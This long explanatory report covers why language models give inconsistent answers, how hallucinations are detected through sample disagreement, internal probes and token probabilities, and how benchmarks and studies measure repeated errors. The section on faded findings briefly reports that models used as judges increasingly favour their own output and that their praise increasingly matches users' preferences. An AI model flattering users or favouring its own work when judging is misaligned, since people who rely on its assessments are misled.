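Large language models often give differently worded answers to a repeated question even at a temperature of zero, which removes random sampling and so should make the answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the American AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which the company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

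All 1,000 texts were the same for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the texts first differed in wording, not fact.

The differences come from rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each number, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A model adds up long lists of numbers to score each token, and if two tokens have almost the same score, rounding can determine which one scores higher. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded one such switch. In one run, the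 model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the parallel threads of a graphics processor (GPU), which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and disputes it. Its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result every time. They attribute the changes instead to the size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. The server's software splits up the additions differently for large and small batches. The number of other people using a service can therefore affect the wording of an answer, even though the model does not use their text to write it.

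The company's fix keeps the order of addition the same whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The fix also slowed processing. On a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on the same fix.

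Rounding can also change whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 setups, varying the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size. They tested a small DeepSeek model that writes out long reasoning on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups, or nearly three problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons at less length, the standard deviation was 1.92 points. Both figures are for a common 16-bit number format and fell to zero with 32-bit numbers, although small differences remained on other tests. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a less demanding fix that adds less than 4% to response time for small batches, but it only narrows the differences.

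Removing the rounding differences, like lowering the temperature, makes answers more repeatable but no more accurate. Yuan and colleagues warn that because rounding contributes to the variation between runs, researchers who treat all of that variation as the model's own uncertainty may severely overestimate it.

### Wording and unannounced updates

Models can be surprisingly sensitive to how a request is worded. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, told several models to decline any question on which their confidence fell below a stated threshold. An instruction that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3, which declined fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds under 80% and only about a third above that. Another model then wrote 20 paraphrases of the instruction. At a threshold of 100%, Gemma declined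 more than 80% of questions with 13 of the paraphrases, and all of them with the most effective one.

A model's answer can also depend on the form of answer requested. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave models engineering problems in which a steel beam carried more than its collapse load or a disk spun faster than its bursting speed. When asked only whether the design was feasible, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design in a new set of problems. When asked for a full set of calculations, they accepted some of the same designs and reported the problem as "solved". Changing the answer format or the instruction about when to decline helped on the original beams but not consistently on new designs, so a prompt that fixes the problem on one set of questions may fail on another.

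Sensitivity to wording differs from run-to-run instability in the strict sense, because the input has changed. A model could always give one answer to one phrasing of a question and the opposite answer to another, so repeating the question word for word would never reveal the sensitivity.

Unannounced updates are harder to study from outside. A provider can replace a model, change its hidden instructions or alter the software that runs it without changing the product name. A user who gets one answer in March and another in June can't tell from those two answers whether anything has changed. In the earlier example with four candidate birthdays, two runs of an unchanged model usually disagree. To detect an update, the user would have to ask many times each month and compare how often each date appears. If the most common date fell from 40 answers in 100 to 10, the drop would be unlikely to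 be due to chance. Researchers avoid the problem by using a model whose files they can download and keep.

### Using disagreement to detect falsehoods

When a model spreads its probability over many answers, as with an obscure person's birthday, repeated samples tend to contradict each other. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses these contradictions to detect hallucinations without a reference text or access to the model's probabilities.

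Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled each of the 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. For each passage, they then sampled 20 more versions at temperature 1. In the most successful variant of SelfCheckGPT, their detection method, another model checks whether each of the 20 versions supports a sentence. The sentence's score is the share that do not, so a sentence supported by 4 of the 20 scores 0.8. They measured how well the scores ranked false sentences above true ones. A random ranking would get 73 out of 100, because 73% of the sentences were false. SelfCheckGPT's best variant got 93, while the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities got 88. Even a crude variant that looks for words that are rare across the samples got 86.

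Comparing answers raises the problem of deciding when two of them agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this in three steps. They sample several answers to a question, usually ten. They then group the answers by meaning, using a language model to judge whether each of two answers implies the other in the context of the question. If both do, the answers belong in the same group. Finally, they calculate the entropy of the groups:

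SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all groups. In the simplest version, p(c) is just the share of the sampled answers that fall into the group. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose that ten answers to a question about a birthday fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. The semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322, or about 1.03 nats. Other splits give:

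| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All ten the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 3 and 2 | 1.03 |
| All ten different | 2.30 |

Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0, and so do ten identical right ones, because the formula does not use the true date. No threshold on the score can therefore separate them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and arithmetic, with six models from 2023. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the wording and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true.

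The grouping step can go wrong. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama model sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wanted to know.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues used a model to extract 150 factual claims from 21 biographies written by GPT-4, and to write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim. This again worked better than asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

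### Errors that a model repeats

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulations" to mean wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use the word for nearly the opposite, an error that persists through every rewording and sampling setting they try. So a claim that a method detects confabulations may refer to the errors that are easiest to catch by repeating the question or to those that are hardest to catch that way.

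"If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that," Farquhar said in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024). For example, a model may repeat a common misconception from its training data or make the same reasoning mistake every time. The method's practical usefulness depends on how many errors are of this kind.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) examined this with seven sets of tasks and four models, three of them from OpenAI. They sampled ten answers to most questions. Among the cases in which the model hallucinated, the share with all the answers in one group, and therefore zero semantic entropy, ranged from 39% on ambiguous general-knowledge questions to 99% on financial summaries.

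The 99% figure probably overstates how often the models repeated exactly the same error. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, not by whether each implied the other. Two summaries that differ only in one name or amount could easily count as the same. Their results for GPT-5.4 suggest that this happened, because a version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity instead of fixed groups did much better on the summaries:

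| Task (AUROC for GPT-5.4) | Semantic entropy with fixed groups | Version with degrees of similarity | Uncertainty from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
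| Long regulatory documents | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

If the summaries had really been identical, degrees of similarity would have contained no information either. However, this version scored only 0.468 on the summaries with the older GPT-4.1-mini, so it is not a reliable fix. The datasets are also small, with 30 to 200 examples each, and the leading methods' margins of error overlap.

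The last column uses the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. A model may give the same answer ten times while one of its tokens has a probability of only 70%, and that low probability can be a useful warning. But of the hallucinations whose answers all fell into one group, 21% to 56%, depending on the task, had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer. Neither disagreement between answers nor token uncertainty would have identified those errors.

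Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. Here are the average results of five of them on question answering:

| Detector (AUROC) | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.685 | 0.630 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| SelfCheckGPT, checking for contradictions | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
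| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Average token probability of a single answer | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| A probe of the network's internal activity | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy scored far lower here than the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, newer models, and some multiple-choice questions, which the original tests left out. Any of these could explain part of the gap. The comparison is still evidence against sampling several answers as a general method, since the token probabilities of a single answer gave better results with less computation. No type of detector was best across all tasks and models.

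Rewording the question could expose some errors that repeating it misses, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest doing this as a form of cross-examination. It would not help with errors that survive rewording. Kim and colleagues found that existing methods had much more trouble detecting and correcting these errors than ones that some rewording could fix. They gave the methods only the original question, so the gap was not an artefact of how they defined the two kinds of error.

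### Signals inside the network

A model's internal activity may contain information that its output leaves out. In 2025, Anthropic reported evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models. The model declines to answer by default, but a familiar name suppresses that default. It answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the signal for a known name, the model said that Batkin played chess.

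This suggests that hallucinations can arise when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. For example, a scientist's name may appear in hundreds of papers but their birthday on only one page. The familiar name would then suppress the refusal, and the model would have to produce a date from almost no information. The evidence comes from a few examples in one model, so it doesn't establish how many ordinary hallucinations have this cause.

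Other researchers look for a signal of truth in a network's internal activity. They record the activity while the network produces answers, label the answers as right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label. The probe in the table above, SAPLMA, had the highest score of the five detectors on all four models. But Li and colleagues trained it on some questions and tested it on others from the same datasets. A probe can do well on such a test by learning which types of question the model tends to get wrong, without finding a signal of truth. Even with training examples from the same task, SAPLMA scored only 0.57 to 0.67 on summaries, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on the use of software tools.

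In a harder test, Farquhar and colleagues trained a similar probe on one set of questions and applied it to another, and its performance fell. Semantic entropy has no training stage, so it doesn't depend on new questions resembling a training set. The probe's drop in performance matters in practice because users ask questions that no developer has labelled, and human reviewers can't label falsehoods they fail to recognise.

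A probe that predicts errors from internal activity might also be detecting a signal that has no effect on what the model does. Kumaran and colleagues tested for an effect by changing the signal. They converted 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA to multiple choice with four options and ran each model with and without a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o's confidence when it had to answer predicted whether it would later decline much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia did.

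For the intervention, the researchers used Gemma 3, whose internal activity they could edit. They took 25 questions that the model had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two groups. Because all 50 answers were correct, the difference would reflect confidence rather than correctness. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

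Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions without any intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that an internal confidence signal affects whether the model declines.

This is much weaker evidence that the signal tracks truth. Between the two extremes, accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Per 100 questions, Gemma gave about 20 right and 14 wrong answers at the low end, and 50 right and 43 wrong at the high end. If the signal separated questions Gemma could answer correctly from those it couldn't, accuracy would have fallen much more as Gemma answered more questions. Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe on Gemma's activity just before it answered, which distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

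GPT-4o's confidence was a far better guide, with an AUROC of 0.90, but the model did not use it well when deciding whether to answer. When it had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% of questions right. When it could decline, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%. Assuming the option to decline did not change the answers it gave, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. Part of the reason it declined so often is that the prompt included a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

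The models responded to stated confidence thresholds, on which Kalai and colleagues base their grading proposal, but didn't follow them exactly. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%. In Kumaran and colleagues' fitted model of its behaviour, however, it declined half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

All these results come from multiple-choice questions that the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The steering vector came from the same question set and prompt as the test. The experiments did not test whether it would have a similar effect on open questions or on models that reason at length before they answer.

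### What agreement between answers is worth

Answers that contradict each other, like the three dates for Kalai's birthday, can't all be true. Disagreement also usually means that the model's probability is spread over several answers, so the model can reasonably be called uncertain. Exceptions include the two correct descriptions of Feynman's birthplace and ambiguous questions with more than one right answer.

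Agreement is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often the model repeats its errors. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and always gives the same answer to those 70. If it also repeats 39% of its 30 errors, the lowest share that Pawar and colleagues found, about 82 answers are stable and 14% of those are wrong. Keeping only the stable answers then cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%. If the model repeats 99% of its errors, nearly all 100 answers are stable and 30% of them are wrong, so checking for agreement barely reduces the error rate. A user who sees ten matching answers can't tell which of these situations applies, because measuring the share of repeated errors requires already having the correct answers.

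Information from outside the model can solve this problem, whereas more samples only give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to produce. Manakul and colleagues compared each GPT-3 passage with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of with 20 further samples. For the best variant of their method, the correlation with human judgements of accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

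## Benchmark results on false and inconsistent answers

Benchmarks come with an answer key, so they can measure how often a model repeats its errors, but most don't. They give a model one attempt at each question, or give it several and count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the share of questions a model solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share it solves in all k. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@4 is 99.8% and its pass^4 is 41%.

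### Easy questions asked many times

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of questions that most people find easy, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One prompt shows coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The 544 prompts form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three close variants. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 79 of the families use images and 57 use only text.

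The main score, family pass^4, gives a model credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers each one correctly on four attempts, or 16 times in all, as Faisal explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (2026). The researchers ran each prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The score presumably averages over the 15 ways of choosing four answers from six. If so, one wrong answer among a family's 24 leaves only 5 of the 15 choices for that prompt free of error, and the model loses two-thirds of the credit for the family.

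Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt and solved every family at least once, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score, 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it still solved nearly every family at least once.

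Getting 16 right answers in a row is a demanding standard, so a fall from 98% to 86% is less alarming than it may look. If a model had a 2% chance of error on every answer and the errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only about 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶). The real models did better. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single attempts, so independent errors would have given it a score of 70%, but it scored 92.4%.

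The model's errors must cluster in some sets of answers. At an error rate of 2.2%, a set of 16 answers contains 0.35 errors on average. Only 7.6% of the sets contain any errors, so those sets must average about 4.6 errors each (0.35/0.076). If the errors were independent, 30% of the sets would contain an error, and those sets would average about 1.2 errors each.

At least two patterns would produce roughly this result:

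| Pattern of errors, at 97.8% accuracy | Families with all 16 answers right | Single prompts right on all four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 70% | 91% |
| The model always fails the same 2.2% of prompts, scattered across families | 91% | 98% |
| The model gets 29% of answers wrong in 7.6% of families, and none elsewhere | 92% | 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's actual score | 92.4% | |

A user who checks an answer by asking again can catch one that changes between runs, but not one that is always wrong. A low family score isn't a direct measure of run-to-run instability, because the score also falls when a model reliably solves one version of a task and reliably fails another.

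Rojas gives a common warning about agents, that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps. With clustered errors, it would do better than this on most tasks and fail repeatedly on a few.

Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports a similar gap in agents, with a substantial difference between pass@k and pass^k for every model tested. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, and barely improved on open-ended tasks. The agents' stated confidence became better calibrated on average, but they did not consistently get better at telling which tasks they would solve. An agent that states 70% confidence before every task and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated,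 but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check.

### How the easy questions were chosen

Google DeepMind selected the seed prompts in Humanity's First Exam because they were hard for models, so the scores are not error rates for ordinary easy questions. The researchers first collected widely shared social media posts about models failing at simple tasks. They then wrote new seeds, tried each one four times on a panel of five models, and kept it only if at least one model failed at least once. Reviewers also had to judge that a failure would have "shock value", meaning it would seem absurd in such a capable model.

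Five models each attempt a seed four times, which gives 20 chances for an error. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of failing, the seed passes this filter 2% of the time, compared with 46% if each attempt has a 3% chance. The filter therefore removes most questions that models almost never get wrong, which presumably include most of the easy questions people ask.

The researchers also kept only seed questions that at least three of four human raters answered correctly. Even on these "easy" questions, according to Faisal, the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models' accuracy.

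Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and another 23% involved miscounting objects. Only 58% of the prompts include images, so models made errors at least twice as often on prompts with images as on text-only prompts. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

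The benchmark mostly measures errors that are relatively easy for people to catch. A wrong count of coffee mugs is a hallucination in the broad sense, but anyone with the picture can check it, which isn't true of an invented birthday.

### The same questions every day for ten weeks

For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then assessed by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions that people might ask about public life, ranging from simple facts to contested topics such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

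The answers were judged on five criteria. Factuality is whether an answer is accurate, and timeliness is whether it is current. Transparency is whether it gives sources and expresses uncertainty. Civic responsibility is whether it is balanced and avoids misinformation. Consistency is whether the model gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind any of the more sensitive civic questions. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. More often, chatbots presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also described rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to the whole country.

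This last error shows why Full Fact needed separate criteria for factuality and consistency. Prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, while many people in England pay for them. A chatbot that always said patients in the UK must pay would be consistent, but it would mislead patients in Scotland.

Asking a chatbot the same question every day for ten weeks reveals errors that a single test would probably miss. Suppose the chatbot answers wrongly 5% of the time, independently on each day. The chance of seeing at least one wrong answer is 5% with a single test and 97% over 70 days.

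But daily testing can't show why an answer changed. The cause may be random sampling, an update to the model, or a new page found through web search. The new answer may be an improvement if the policy has changed. And 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots err in general, so Full Fact's findings are most useful as evidence about the kinds of failure that occur.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

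Tests of factual recall use far more questions and usually let the model decline to answer. One of the best known is AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on version 1.1, updated on 7 November 2026. This was the lowest among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

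Artificial Analysis calculates the 4.2% rate by dividing the model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The rate therefore measures how often the model states something false when it fails to give the right answer, not the share of its answers that were false. If Gemini 4 Carbon got exactly 45% of the questions right, it would have answered 4.2% of the other 55% wrongly, or about 2.3% of all questions. Those wrong answers would make up about 4.9% of the answers it gave. At the same 4.2% rate, higher accuracy would lower both of these shares.

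The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 20 |
| Wrong | 9 | 8 |
| Declined | 1 | 72 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 9% | 8% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 9% | 29% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 10% |

Model B does far better than model A on the last measure but far worse on the one above it. A reader should be more suspicious of an answer from model B than of one from model A, since 29% of B's answers are false. The last measure is still useful because it separates a model's tendency to guess rather than decline to answer from its knowledge. Model A answers many questions correctly but almost never declines to answer the rest, which would be dangerous on a harder set of questions.

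Real models also differ in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini declined most questions, while o4-mini declined almost none. Their hallucination rates would be 25% and 97%, respectively, by Artificial Analysis's method.

News reports often don't make clear which questions a hallucination rate is a percentage of. Voss writes that Grok 4.2, the best of 25 models in an earlier comparison based on AA-Omniscience, hallucinated on roughly 22% of complex questions. If that is the same measure, the figure was 22% of the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. The fall from 22% to 4.2% still looks like substantial progress, though the two comparisons used different versions of the benchmark and may have had different rules about which models qualified.

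AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall without looking anything up. Many chatbots now search the web, so they have to find a page and read it correctly instead of remembering the fact. Search helps most with obscure or recent facts, but it introduces a new kind of falsehood, in which the model cites a real page that doesn't support its claim.

HalluHard, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, measures hallucination in conversations of several turns. The conversations begin with 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, chosen to be difficult. Models must cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge retrieves the sources to check whether they support what the model wrote. Even with web search, the best system in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.5, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Much stronger models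 have appeared since, so this figure is not a guide to current error rates.

Citations can also be less reliable than the answers they accompany. Voss describes an October 2026 study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which the three lowest-ranked platforms had higher error rates for citations than for answers overall. On those platforms, the presence of a link is a poor sign of accuracy.

### Reported weaknesses that have faded

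Models are now replaced so quickly that many published error rates describe systems few people still use. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford University study published on 2 November, measured how quickly such findings go out of date. Queen and Zou repeated the tests for 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026.

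For each finding, they fitted a trend to the size of the effect across release dates and compared the trend's value in September 2026 with the original result. They called a finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the effect remained. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

The finding that language models often invent references is among those that no longer hold for recent models. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invent citations. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on their study, puts the rate for the leading models at or close to zero.

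"Expired" is a looser standard than that. The threshold is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so the finding would have counted as expired even if the trend still predicted that about one reference in nine was invented. A finding can also expire while the effect remains strong in particular models, and Queen and Zou report that some models still invent citations.

Which errors have faded and which have only weakened fits the mathematical results fairly well. Models have largely stopped miscounting letters, an error DeepSeek-V3 made with the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and they no longer tend to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. With both references and letter counts, the training data contained enough information but the model used it badly. Hallucinations in specialised subjects and invented names of software packages have become weaker but haven't disappeared. Obscure facts are the most likely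 to appear only once in the training data, so the theory would predict that errors about them last longer. The match is suggestive, but the study didn't test the theory.

Three findings grew stronger. Models used as judges increasingly prefer their own output, and models' praise increasingly matches the user's existing preferences. Models have also become worse at producing evenly distributed random numbers.

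The findings that faded call for caution because the original prompts have been public for years, and developers know about famous failures such as counting the letters in "strawberry". They may have fixed the published examples more thoroughly than the underlying weakness. Yang and Wang saw something similar on a small scale when prompts that worked on their original beams did not work consistently on new designs. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of its 544 prompts private to limit this problem.

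Leading models fail at simple tasks in Humanity's First Exam, while the Stanford study finds that such failures go away. These results are compatible because the studies chose their questions differently. In the Stanford study, Queen and Zou used the same questions as the models improved. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and kept the ones that recent models still failed. One would expect both results if developers keep fixing known errors and users keep finding others.

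Low error rates in the newest models don't quickly rid the scientific literature of false references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and found a sharp rise in non-existent references after language models came into wide use. Its conservative estimate for 2025 alone is 146,932. Many of those papers came from people using models from 2024 and 2025, and not necessarily the best ones available. Even a small error rate produces many false references when enough people use the tools without checking.

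Research has the same delay. Turner points to an April 2026 article that found that doctoral students did better than generative AI, but the AI it tested was GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

### Why benchmarks rank models differently

Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience among models above the accuracy threshold, but it came fifth on Humanity's First Exam, 12 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. These results are compatible because a model can be good at recognising that it doesn't know a date and still misjudge the direction of an arrow in a picture. For summarising, Voss cites a July 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which GPT-5.4 hallucinated in 7% of summaries and the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3.3%. A summary doesn't require the model to recall facts, and a short one that stays close to the source has few opportunities for error.

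The scoring rule affects how much models differ, even on the same questions. The top five models on Humanity's First Exam score within about two percentage points of each other on single attempts, but their scores spread over 12 points on whole families. A company choosing a model for occasional questions might reasonably treat the five as equal, but the family score is more relevant for an automated process that runs thousands of times without supervision.

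Question selection can also favour one developer. Google DeepMind's selection panel had four models from Google and Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the seeds that survived the filter are more likely to reflect weaknesses of Gemini and Claude models. If newer versions inherit some of those weaknesses, OpenAI's models would have an advantage unrelated to their general reliability. Nobody has shown that this explains the ranking, but a panel with equal numbers from each company would have removed the doubt.

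Some differences between the models' scores are too small to be meaningful. With 136 families, each one counts for about 0.7 points. Treating the families as a random sample gives a margin of error of about ±4 or 5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and ±7 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Astra's lead over Carbon is probably real, but Carbon's 7-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 could be partly luck.

Repeating a test on the same models can change their order. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented citations, compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and again in September, using the same model names, prompt, questions, temperature and random seed. The gap between the two models was 0.3 percentage points both times, but a different model led on each date, so the researchers declined to rank them. The publication dates of the cited papers made a much larger difference.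 Most of the models tested recognised genuine papers from 2021 to 2023 reasonably often, but flagged far more of the genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 as invented. The two Anthropic models, whose training data are more recent, did not show this increase.

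## Comparisons between model error and human error

A model's error rate is hard to interpret without some idea of how people would do on the same questions. People also state falsehoods in good faith and answer the same question differently on different days, so neither failure by itself distinguishes models from human experts. A useful comparison has to look at how the errors arise and which questions they affect.

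### False memories and bluffing

Ordinary memory can produce something close to a hallucination. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, had people study lists of 12 words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", that were all associated with a word missing from the list, in this case "sleep". When people wrote down the list from memory straight afterwards, they included the missing word 40% of the time. On a later test, they recognised it with high confidence. In a second experiment with more lists, they falsely recalled the missing word 55% of the time.

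The missing word is plausible because it fits the other words on the list, and the participants had no reason to deceive anyone. How often people falsely recall it depends heavily on the list. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists, all designed to produce the effect. The most effective lists led at least 60% of people to recall the missing word, and the least effective only about 10%. A single false-memory rate for people would therefore be as hard to interpret as a single hallucination rate for a model.

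Some people with brain injuries or dementia remember whole events that never happened. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017), a study of 20 such patients, describes confabulators as feeling strongly that their false memories are right. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* gives the example of a patient who claims to have spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was in hospital. Clinicians distinguish spontaneous confabulations from provoked ones, which patients produce in reply to a question. A chatbot's false answer is closer to the provoked kind, which healthy people can also produce to fill a gap in memory, according to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of the research.

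In one theory, confabulation is a mistake about where a memory came from. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* describes the idea that spontaneous confabulations are true memories displaced in time. For example, a patient who describes a recent weekend with a friend may be remembering one from years earlier. In a rival theory, provoked confabulations come from trying to retrieve something from a damaged memory.

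Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams. A student who doesn't know a date may write a plausible one, because a blank earns nothing. The student usually knows that the answer is a guess, whereas someone who falsely remembers seeing "sleep" on a word list believes it was there.

### How often people contradict themselves

In a 2008 experiment, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. On average, the mean of a person's two guesses was closer to the truth than either guess alone.

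This result implies that the guesses varied partly at random. Suppose that each guess is off by a fixed amount b plus a random amount with variance σ². The expected squared error is b² + σ² for one guess and b² + σ²/2 for the mean of two, if the random parts are independent. If b and σ are both 10, averaging reduces the expected squared error from 200 to 150. If each person always gave the same answer, σ would be zero and averaging would not help. An immediate second guess gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a second guess three weeks later gave about a third.

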